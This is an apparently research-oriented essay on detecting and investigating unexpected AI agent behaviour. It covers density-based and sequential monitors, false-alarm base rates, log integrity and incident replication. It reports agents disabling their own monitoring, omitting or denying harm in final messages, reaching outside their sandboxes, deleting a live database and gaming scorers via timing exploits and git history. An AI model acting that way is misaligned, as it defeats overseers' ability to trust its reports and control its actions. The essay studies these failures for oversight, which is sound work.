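A more direct approach would be to train a model on normal behaviour and raise an alarm when it assigns a new run a low probability. For continuous data such as images, the model gives a probability density instead, which is probability per unit of volume. Researchers once expected this method to recognise unfamiliar inputs reliably.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers scored 2.39, where a lower score means a higher density. Each image consists of 3,072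 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density around 2^3300 times higher for the house numbers. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher density to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

This happens partly because the most probable outcome need not be a typical one. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent choices, taking the usual option each time with probability 0.9. A normal run contains about 10 unusual choices, and any particular run with 10 has a probability of about 8 in 10^15. A run with no unusual choices has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, which makes it 3.5 billion times more probable than any particular normal run. Yet it would be strange to see, and might mean that the agent is stuck in a routine. An alarm for low probabilities could not flag this run without also flagging every normal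 one.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an equation that makes the condition exact. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs, Q the distribution of unusual ones and p the learned model. Then:

average of log p over P − average of log p over Q = D(Q‖p) − D(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and H is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. We want the left side to be positive, so that normal inputs get higher probabilities than unusual ones. If the model fits normal inputs well, D(P‖p) is close to zero, but the left side can still be negative if the unusual inputs vary much less than the normal ones. In the example with 100 choices, normal runs have an entropy of 46.9 bits and the run that never varies has zero. D(Q‖p) is 15.2 bits, so the left side is 15.2 − 0 + 0 − 46.9 = −31.7 bits, which is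 the same factor of 3.5 billion. More training data would not help, because the model in this example is already perfect.

Continuous data pose a further problem because their densities depend on the scale of measurement, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a monitor records how long each run takes, and the density per second is 0.02 at 1 second and 0.001 at 100 seconds. The longer run looks 20 times less likely. If the monitor records the natural logarithm of the time instead, each density is multiplied by the number of seconds, giving 0.02 and 0.1. The shorter run now looks five times less likely, although the agent's behavior is the same. This problem does not affect a plain list of tool calls, but it can arise when a detector turns the calls into continuous numbers and estimates their density.

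Researchers have proposed many repairs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether an input's likelihood is close to that of normal inputs, so a suspiciously high likelihood can also count as unusual. This worked in several cases where the simpler method had failed. The test would catch the agent that always takes the usual option, but a run with ten unusual choices has a typical probability even if all ten were attempts to find an answer file.

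Another repair, from *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), adjusts the score for complexity because the paper found that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that look less like stored normal examples. This restored the expected order across ten pairs of datasets. But it worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the model only the noise. The useful information must have come from the comparison with stored examples, which set the amount of noise, and not from the density model's assessment of the image.

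*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than models trained to classify inputs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that most attempts to fix this share the weakness of reducing everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers.

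For text, one promising approach is to compare two models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) divides the probability that a fine-tuned language model gives a document by the probability that the original model gives it. If the model was fine-tuned on legal documents, a high ratio suggests that a new document is also a legal document. Common words and simple sentences raise both probabilities, so their effect largely cancels out. Laskey's index of surprise also compares two models, but only once the outcome is complete, whereas a monitor needs a comparison it can update while the agent runs.

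### Testing after every step

Checking after every step gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, just as checking many features of a batch does. The Bonferroni correction would limit false alarms, but the monitor would need to know in advance how many steps the agent will take.

A running likelihood ratio avoids this. Let p be the monitor's model and q a rival chosen before the run. Starting from M₀ = 1, the monitor updates the ratio after each observation:

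Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × q(xₜ | earlier observations) / p(xₜ | earlier observations)

The ratio grows when the rival predicts the next observation better, and shrinks when the monitor's model does. If the monitor's model is right, the ratio has no tendency to grow on average. To see why, weight each possible multiplier by the probability of getting it:

Σ p(x) × q(x) / p(x) = Σ q(x) ≤ 1

In the 20-task example, suppose the rival solve rate is 0.3. A solve multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.02 = 15, and a failure multiplies it by 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71. If the true rate is 0.02, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × (0.7/0.98) = 1, so the ratio's expected value stays the same from task to task, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

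A gambler who starts with 1 unit in a fair game is unlikely ever to have 1,000. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this precise. If the monitor's model is right and α is the allowed false-alarm rate, then:

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any step) ≤ α

The proof only requires the game to be fair. Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/α, or after n steps if that never happens. No stopping rule of this kind can raise the gambler's average money above 1. Because the gambler's money is never negative, this average is also at least 1/α times the probability of having reached 1/α, so that probability is at most α. The argument works for every n, so the bound holds however long the agent runs and however often the monitor checks the evidence. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this guarantee an e-process.

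Suppose the overseer allows a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, so the threshold is 1,000, and the agent solves tasks 4, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 19. The ratio is 5.5 after task 4, 42 after task 7, 448 after task 9 and 3,430 after task 12, so the monitor can raise an alarm with eight tasks still to go. By the end of the batch the ratio is about 102,500.

As with Laskey's straw model, a poor rival model can cause missed alarms but not false ones. However, the guarantee limits false alarms only if p, the monitor's own model, correctly describes normal behaviour, and for most agents nobody can write down such a p.

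### Applying the test to agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio from examples. A verifier, usually a language model, scores an agent's progress after each step. The method compares the pattern of scores in runs that ended in a correct answer with the pattern in runs that ended in a wrong one. A large ratio suggests that the current run will end in a wrong answer, and the monitor can stop it early.

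They don't have to model the scores directly. At each step they train a simple classifier to estimate the probability g that the run will succeed, and Bayes' rule then gives the ratio:

Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

π is the overall share of runs that succeed. If 60 per cent succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20 per cent chance of success, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, which means the scores so far are six times as probable for a failing run as for a successful one.

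Because this ratio is only an estimate, Ville's inequality no longer guarantees that a threshold of 1/α will keep the false-alarm rate at or below α. E-valuator instead takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest ratio each one reached, and picks a threshold that few of them exceeded, with a margin for the limited number of runs. The false-alarm rate then stays below the target with high probability, even if the estimated ratios are poor.

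Sadhuka and colleagues tested this with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. On one set of questions, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, E-valuator caught 78 per cent of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31 per cent of successful ones. The verifier's uncalibrated scores caught 84 per cent but wrongly flagged 60 per cent. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping unpromising runs preserved 86 per cent of the agent's original accuracy while generating 84 per cent as much text.

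A false-alarm rate of 31 per cent may be tolerable when a false alarm only means restarting a mathematics problem. With the paper's settings, limiting false alarms to 5 per cent requires at least 116 successful calibration runs, and limiting them to 0.1 per cent requires over 10,000. With fewer runs than a limit requires, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simpler monitor would be enough. Theirs raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold calibrated on labelled examples. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics problems and on conversations in which a language model might produce harmful text. The version with a threshold of 1/α exceeded its allowed false-alarm rate for one language model, at limits of 5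 and 10 per cent. The version with a calibrated threshold and the simpler monitor both stayed within their limits.

On the mathematics problems, the simple monitor detected a similar share of wrong answers but earlier, typically about halfway through the solution. On the conversations, the simple monitor detected more harmful text in one dataset and the calibrated E-valuator did in the other. Sadhuka and colleagues had also tried a calibrated threshold on the raw scores, which caught only 36 per cent of failing runs on the set of questions where E-valuator caught 78 per cent. The two papers used different verifiers, which may explain much of the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues found that the quality of the scores matters a great deal. At a false-alarm limit of around 30 per cent, scores from a specialised verifier caught over 90 per cent of wrong answers, while the language model's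 own confidence in its words caught about half.

Calibration assumes that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. This matters more for surprising agents than for ordinary ones, because a new scaffold or an unmeasured capability may break the assumption. The promised false-alarm rate may then not hold when the overseer most needs it. These monitors also look for runs that will fail or cause harm, so when an agent solves a task that should have been beyond it, its scores may look like those of any other success.

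### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if serious events are rare. Suppose an organisation runs 10 million trajectories, of which 1 in 100,000 is serious, and its monitor detects 99 per cent of the serious ones and raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent of the others. The monitor catches 99 of the 100 serious trajectories but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 alarms is real.

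At ten minutes per alarm, people would spend almost 1,700 hours reviewing them. The false-alarm rate affects this workload far more than the detection rate does, as the following figures show with detection held at 99 per cent.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 700,000 | 99 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 3% | 300,000 | 99 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1 in 100 |
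| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 1 in 2 |

The first two rates are roughly those of TraceAegis in its two main tests. Over 90 per cent of its alarms in those tests were correct, but half of the runs were abnormal. With the same error rates, TraceAegis would be nearly useless as the only filter in this example. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) similarly argues that many tests of detectors for other kinds of data contain far more anomalies than real settings, where the probability of an anomaly is usually only slightly above zero.

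An e-process does not remove this problem because its guarantee applies to each run separately. A limit of 0.1 per cent per run still allows up to 10,000 false alarms in 10 million runs. To expect no more than 100, the overseer would have to raise the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000. The six solves' final ratio of 102,500 would just exceed that threshold, but the alarm would come after task 19 or 20 instead of after task 12.

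A second monitor can help by rechecking the flagged runs. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 real alarms and only 10 false ones would remain. But two monitors are likely to share some mistakes, because an unusual but harmless run may trigger both. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 would remain.

### What an alarm leaves open

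Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe a flagged run as potentially anomalous behaviour "requiring further investigation". Suppose TraceAegis flags a run in which the hospital agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The same rule would be broken whether the recommendation tool was faulty, an attacker had altered its response, or the user had asked for something odd. In the company's test, the testers knew why the agent had written its report too early because they had planted the instruction themselves.

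TrajAD narrows the search by pointing to a step, but the step where a run first looks wrong may come long after the cause. An agent that opens an answer file at step 40 may have learned where to find it from an error message at step 5. A likelihood ratio doesn't identify the cause either, even when it is enormous. In the 20-task example, the ratio would reach 102,500 no matter what had produced the six solves.

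## Confirming what happened and testing for chance

### Preserving the records

The likelihood ratio of 102,500 applies only if the agent solved six tasks, and so far the overseer has seen only a score sheet with a 6 on it. The first job after an alarm is to copy the evidence needed to check that score, because a system may delete the sandbox after a run or overwrite old logs.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say that investigators need, among other things, the timestamped inputs and outputs of each part of the agent and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Rerunning the incident also requires the exact model version, the scaffold and the random seeds. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. In 2025, Anthropic's default was 30 days, so an overseer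 who started looking in the sixth week might find the logs gone. Some approved customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing.

In the example, the overseer should save the agent's final files for all 20 tasks, including the 14 failures, along with the scorer's version and output. It should keep these copies where the agent cannot change them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

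### Checking the outcome against a second record

An agent's own log is not enough to confirm what happened, because agents have reportedly interfered with their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent's summary of its work can be just as unreliable. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents as experiments and compared what agents claimed with the state of the environment afterwards. Agents built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and their final messages omitted or denied it in 77 of them.

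A record can also be wrong when the agent has not altered it. The scaffold usually writes the record, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that one widely used scaffold, SWE-agent, can omit tool calls. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed the omission.

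Cryptographic seals such as hash chains cannot detect records that were false when written. In a hash chain, each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so later edits are detectable. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to another scaffold and made the scaffold write false records in 28 runs, by omitting a reply or inventing a sentence. The chain passed verification every time because nobody had changed the records after the scaffold wrote them.

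Careful reading does little better. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked language models and people to spot the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, judged by majority verdict, did worse, flagging 37 and 10 per cent. The researchers had more success with a second record, a separate ledger of the messages between the scaffold and the model. They compared it with the scaffold's record to find entries that appeared only in the ledger (omissions) or only in the record (fabrications). On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

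Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that some conclusions require the second record. Suppose a company claims that its agent never broke a certain rule, and the only records come from the agent and the team that runs it. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent broke the rule once and nobody recorded it. The records are identical in both, so no reliable method can confirm the claim from them. Disproving the claim can be much easier, because one well-documented violation is enough.

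To check the six solves, the overseer can load the saved files into a fresh copy of the environment and rerun the scorer on both the failures and the passes. A pass that does not reappear suggests a false record or an inconsistent scorer. If all six reappear, the score sheet matches what the scorer reports, but this does not show that the agent properly solved the tasks, because a faulty scorer may make the same mistake twice.

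### Finding the process responsible

A record can prove that something happened without showing what caused it. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record proves that someone sent the fourth email, but Zhao and colleagues leave the sender undecided until another record identifies it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) therefore stresses the need to know which identity each tool call used.

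People can also blame an agent for something it did not do. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident reports against more detailed sources, they corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted. In one of the two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

The opposite mistake nearly happened during the training of ROME, an open-source agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a cloud firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal resources, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The firewall did not depend on the agent's log, so the alerts confirmed that the activity had occurred outside the log, but they did not show what had sent the traffic. The team first treated the alerts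 as a conventional security problem, such as misconfigured limits on outgoing traffic or an intruder.

The violations then recurred across several runs at irregular times. The recurrence made a one-off accident unlikely, and the irregular timing counted against a scheduled job, but an intruder or a lasting misconfiguration could still have been responsible. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system data and training traces. The traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. An outside intruder working independently would have had no reason to be active only during those episodes.

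The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent started the tool calls and code that led to the traffic, which ruled out a separate program that happened to run at the same time. The agent was not simply following instructions either, because the task prompts had not asked for any of this activity and the tasks did not require it. The sandbox had also failed, since it would have contained the traffic if it had worked as intended.

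The paper gives no figures for how closely the timestamps matched, and a match is weaker evidence on a busier system. If one agent ran code 5 per cent of the time, the probability that ten unrelated alerts would all arrive while it was doing so would be 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If 50 such agents shared the servers and worked independently, at least one would be running code 92 per cent of the time, and ten unrelated alerts would all coincide with some agent's activity about 45 per cent of the time. ROME's training platform can run tens of thousands of environments at once. At that scale, investigators also need to know which machine or sandbox each connection came from.

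Even a leading AI company can be slow to trace an incident to its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

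### Counting the opportunities

Once the overseer has confirmed the six solves and traced them to the agent, chance is the simplest explanation left to test. The probability of six or more solves in one batch is about 1.95 in a million if the monitor's model is right. Multiplying this by the number of batches gives the expected number of such surprises:

1,000 batches: 1,000 × 0.00000195 ≈ 0.002

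1,000,000 batches: 1,000,000 × 0.00000195 ≈ 2

An overseer who has watched 1,000 batches therefore has little reason to attribute such a surprise to chance. After a million independent batches, the probability of at least one is about 86 per cent, so chance could easily explain the first one.

It can be hard to decide which batches to count. Suppose 500 teams each run 2,000 batches, and any team that sees six solves asks the same expert for help. Each team expects only 0.004 such surprises, so it is right to be puzzled when one occurs. But the teams run a million batches in total, so the expert should expect about two calls even if nothing unusual is going on. The expert never hears about the ordinary batches, but should count every batch that would have been reported if it had produced six solves. If other striking results would also have prompted a call, such as an unusually fast solution,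 the probability per batch must include those too.

Companies can make such a count if they keep their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The company found six runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about 1 in 23,500. But this average is a poor guide to any particular test. All six runs involved the environments of one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Four came from a single test whose fictional target shared its name with a real website.

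Repeated attempts at the same thing also create opportunities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends them billions. If attempt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

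A success that looks nearly impossible in one attempt can be likely over many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The chance is higher if the probability varies between attempts but still averages 0.001.

Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each test query to estimate the probability that the query will produce a certain behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were correct to within a factor of ten. An overseer with similar data could estimate in advance how often a rare event should occur.

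Hidden retries could fully explain the six solves. Suppose the monitor's 0.02 is the probability of success on a single attempt, but the scaffold gives the agent 18 independent attempts at each task and records a pass if any of them works. The probability of a pass is then 1 − 0.98^18, or about 0.3, and the expected number of passes in 20 tasks is about six, even though the agent is exactly as capable as the monitor thought. The overseer should check how many attempts lie behind each pass before considering more unusual explanations.

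### When outcomes share a cause

The figure of 1.95 in a million also assumes that the tasks are independent. If one cause, such as a lucky guess about a software library, can lead to several solves, the solves would tend to occur together even if the average were still 0.4 per batch.

A beta-binomial distribution is a simple way to model this. Each batch gets its own success rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution, and the agent attempts all 20 tasks at that rate. Most batches have a rate close to zero and a few have a high one. Two numbers, a and b, set the shape of the beta distribution. They follow from the average rate, 0.02, and the correlation ρ between any two tasks in a batch. For a correlation of 0.3:

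a + b = (1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.7/0.3 = 2.333

a = 0.02 × 2.333 = 0.0467

b = 0.98 × 2.333 = 2.287

The probability of solving the first task is a/(a + b), which is still 0.02. If the agent solves it, the probability of solving the second rises to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), or 0.31, and later successes are also much less surprising than the first.

To get the probability of no solves, multiply together the probabilities of failing each task after failing all the previous ones:

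P(0) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 19)/(a + b + 19) = 0.891

Each further probability follows from the one before:

P(k + 1) = P(k) × (20 − k)/(k + 1) × (a + k)/(b + 19 − k)

This gives 0.039 for one solve, 0.019 for two, 0.012 for three, 0.009 for four and 0.006 for five. Together with P(0), these add up to 0.976, leaving 0.024 for six or more. That probability has risen from about 2 in a million to about 2 in 100, a factor of roughly 12,000, although the average success rate is unchanged.

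| Correlation between tasks | Probability of no solves | Probability of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.024 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between tasks, which would be hard to notice, makes six or more solves about 37 times as likely. A claim that a result had a probability of two in a million is therefore no more reliable than the evidence that the tasks were independent.

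If correlation between tasks explains this batch, similar batches should have occurred before. With a correlation of 0.3, about 1 batch in 42 should contain six or more solves, so if the overseer has records of 1,000 comparable batches, about 24 should look like this one. If none do, the tasks were not that strongly correlated before, and any shared cause must be new. A leaked answer file or a change in the agent would then be more plausible than ordinary luck.

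### Running it again

The most direct test of chance is to repeat the event. For agents, the largest example is ROGUE-AI, the system that Wang and colleagues built to replicate reported incidents. It treats each report as a claim that some hazard in the environment makes harm more likely, and measures the difference:

τ = P(harm, with the hazard in place) − P(harm, with the hazard removed)

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared the database. In the replication, a user asks the agent to fix a bug in an application whose tests also use the live database, so running the tests to check the fix wipes the data. The matched control differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions where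 the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

AI agents did most of the work of finding reports and building replications, and a model from a different company reviewed each build. Ordinary code, not the AI agents, determined whether harm had occurred by inspecting the files, database rows, sent messages and other traces left after each session. From 253 reports, the system built 108 replications of 96 incidents. The main experiment ran five models three times in each condition, for 6,439 finished sessions, including tests of defences.

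Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. A gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

ROGUE-AI's headline figure is that it reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of its 108 replications, but only 57 of them (53 per cent) produced harm in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues then reproduced 39 of the other 51 by trying older or weaker models, giving agents more turns and restoring details from the original reports. The controls received the same changes, so the extra successes are not meaningless, but someone who keeps trying to reproduce an event will usually succeed. The 89 per cent shows how many of these harms the researchers could reproduce at all, and the rates from the main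 experiment are a better guide to how often they happen.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of a rate. In a replication of unauthorised wiki edits, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 3 sessions at first, and in 12 of 30 when the researchers repeated the test. In the Replit case, it caused no harm in 60 repeated sessions, although the average across all models was harm in about half. A rerun should therefore use the same model and scaffold as the original event. Outside investigators may not have access to these. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR wants AI companies to let independent researchers run every model involved in a serious incident.

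Investigators can also repeat a single decision. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the point just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose its next step five more times. They classed only 14 sessions as rare slips, in which the model seldom made the same choice again. In most of the others, a single change, such as removing the request that led to the step or adding a warning, at least halved the rate of harm. This method tests whether the final decision was a fluke, but not whether the agent reached that point by chance.

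To test whether the six solves were luck, the overseer could rerun the same agent on the same 20 tasks in fresh copies of the environment. The overseer picked out the first batch from thousands because it was extreme, but the rerun is not selected that way, so its result needs no correction for the other batches. If the first result was luck and the tasks are independent, the expected number of solves is again 0.4, and the chance of three or more is 0.7 per cent. If the agent's real success rate is 0.3, that chance is 96 per cent. Three solves would therefore be a sensible threshold, provided the overseer sets it before the rerun and does not keep rerunning until the agent reaches it.

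A poor result in the rerun would make chance a more plausible explanation, but wouldn't prove it. Someone may have removed a leaked file between the two batches, or the agent may have held back the second time. The fresh copies might also lack something that helped the agent the first time, such as files left over from an earlier task.

A good result in the second batch would be strong evidence against chance, but it would not show whether the agent relied on an answer file or on skill, because the file may still be available and the agent will probably still have the skill. Anthropic's review describes four runs of the same test in which the model broke into the same real company's systems. Those runs depended on both the open internet connection and the model's ability to exploit weaknesses in the systems, and further runs with the connection open could not have separated the two. ROGUE-AI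 can link harm to a particular hazard because its controls remove that hazard and change nothing else. To do the same for the six solves, the overseer first needs an idea of what to remove.

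## Testing for faults in the task, the scorer or the environment

An environment fault can look like a sudden gain in ability, because the forecast of 0.02 is still based on the task's original difficulty. The answers may have leaked, the scorer may accept wrong solutions, or the agent may have a resource the task's designers did not intend, such as an internet connection or a result left in memory.

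Agents that write code for graphics chips provide many examples. Their usual task is to write a kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) that gives the same results as a reference program in less time. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 kernels from its model exploited a fault in the timing. The timer covered only the chip's main queue of work, so kernels that used another queue seemed to finish early, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent, for exploits. In the most common one, the kernel calculated with less precision than the task required and then converted the results to the expected format. In another, the agent replaced the timing functions with versions that reported shorter times.

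### Listing how the model could fail

Laskey's rebuttals, the conditions under which a part of a model does not apply, can organise the search for such faults. The overseer writes down each assumption behind the forecast, lists what would make it false, and adds a way to check. For a coding benchmark, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Rebuttal | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot see the answers | The project's history contains the finished code | Search a fresh sandbox for the answers, and the trajectories for commands that read the history |
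| The agent has no outside help | It can download a later version of the same software | Review network traffic and installed packages |
| Each task starts clean | Files or memory still hold earlier results | Run the task alone on a new machine |
| The agent cannot affect the scoring | It edited the tests or the timer | Score its code on a separate machine with the original tests |
| Only correct code passes | The tests cover little of the task | Submit an empty solution and a deliberately wrong one |
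| Passing code works in general | It returns constants that suit the test inputs | Try new inputs |
| The reference solution is sound | It is wrong, or needlessly slow | Ask an expert to solve the task without seeing it |
| The tasks match those behind the forecast | Someone has changed the tasks, the tools or the scorer | Compare versions and settings |
| Any of the above | The assumption fails for a reason not listed | Investigate further if the evidence points here |

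The last row is what Laskey calls a "ceteris non paribus" ("other things not being equal") rebuttal. It allows for an assumption failing in some unspecified way, and nobody needs to work out the details unless such a failure becomes probable.

Some checks are expensive, so the overseer should start with the rebuttals that the surprise has made more probable. Laskey uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

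odds of the rebuttal after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the rebuttal is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Which tasks the agent solved can separate the explanations much better than how many it solved, since most of them predict more passes than usual. Suppose exactly six of the 20 tasks come from one code repository, and the agent solved only those six. If a scorer fault affected all 20 tasks equally, the probability that six passes would fall on those tasks would be 1 in 38,760. If the repository's history had leaked the answers, this pattern would be almost certain. An overseer who noticed the pattern only afterwards should allow for others that would have looked just as striking. Even with 100 such patterns, the evidence would favour the leak by nearly 400 to 1. A leak that seemed a tenth as probable as a general scorer fault before the batch would now be about 39 times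 more probable, provided both explain the number of solves equally well.

The same pattern is also evidence for other explanations specific to that repository, such as broken tests or real skill with that software. The overseer can search the repository's history for the answers and submit empty solutions to the six tasks to see whether they pass. If neither check finds a fault, real skill and faults not yet listed both become more probable, because something must still explain the pattern.

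### Finding faults that nobody listed

A language model that reviews trajectories may also overlook a fault that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* reports a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 was shown one action from a test on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The agent had used "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes, to retrieve the official fix. Claude called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after being told that some agents were copying fixes this way. This was a single trial, but a judge could miss the exploit because programmers often read a project's history for good reasons.

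Hodoscope is a tool that helps people find such behaviour without saying in advance what to look for. Detectors of the kind that TraceAegis represents judge one trajectory at a time, whereas Hodoscope compares groups of trajectories, such as those of different models on the same benchmark. It works in five steps:

1. Split each trajectory into single actions and have a language model summarise what the agent did and why. The summary leaves out the names of files and projects, so reading part of a file looks much the same in a web framework as in a physics library.
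2. Use an embedding model to turn each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for similar summaries. An algorithm called t-SNE then places the summaries on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
3. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, by placing a small smooth hump at every action and averaging the humps.
4. Subtract the average density of the other groups from the density of the group of interest, and colour the map by the result.
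5. Have a person open some of the actions where the group is over-represented, read the originals and decide whether they are a problem.

For K groups, the difference at a point p on the map for group g is:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

Here f_g is the density of group g. Hodoscope can also suggest an order for reading the actions. The order starts where the difference is largest, then favours actions that combine a large difference with a long distance from those already chosen, so that the reviewer doesn't read the same trick repeatedly.

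The researchers made their main discovery with the tool in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software libraries. They compared 15 models, and the map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed a cluster of commands that read the project's history. The agent had been copying the original code from that history. After the researchers reported this, the benchmark's maintainers removed the old history and tested the models again.

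| Model | Score before the repair | Score after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 12.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 12.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 12.6 |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, as they would be on a set of 16 tasks. Four of the models therefore lost the equivalent of two tasks, which could easily happen by chance. If GPT-5.2-Codex had the same 56 per cent chance of solving each task in both runs, it would lose two or more tasks about 30 per cent of the time. A similar calculation for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost five, gives about 5 per cent. But its trajectories also show the copying, and its average runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code itself.

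Hodoscope also reduced the number of actions a person had to read before reaching a confirmed exploit, by a factor of between 6 and 23. On Commit0, the first action it suggested was an exploit, while a reviewer reading actions at random would need to read about six. The figures were 4 and 91 on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks agents can pass only by cheating, and 3 and 29 on SWE-bench. The reduction was smallest on Commit0 because 17 per cent of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the history, so a random search would also find one quickly. These figures come from fixed rules that recognise known exploits. They show how soon an exploit appears in the list, but a reviewer still has to recognise it.

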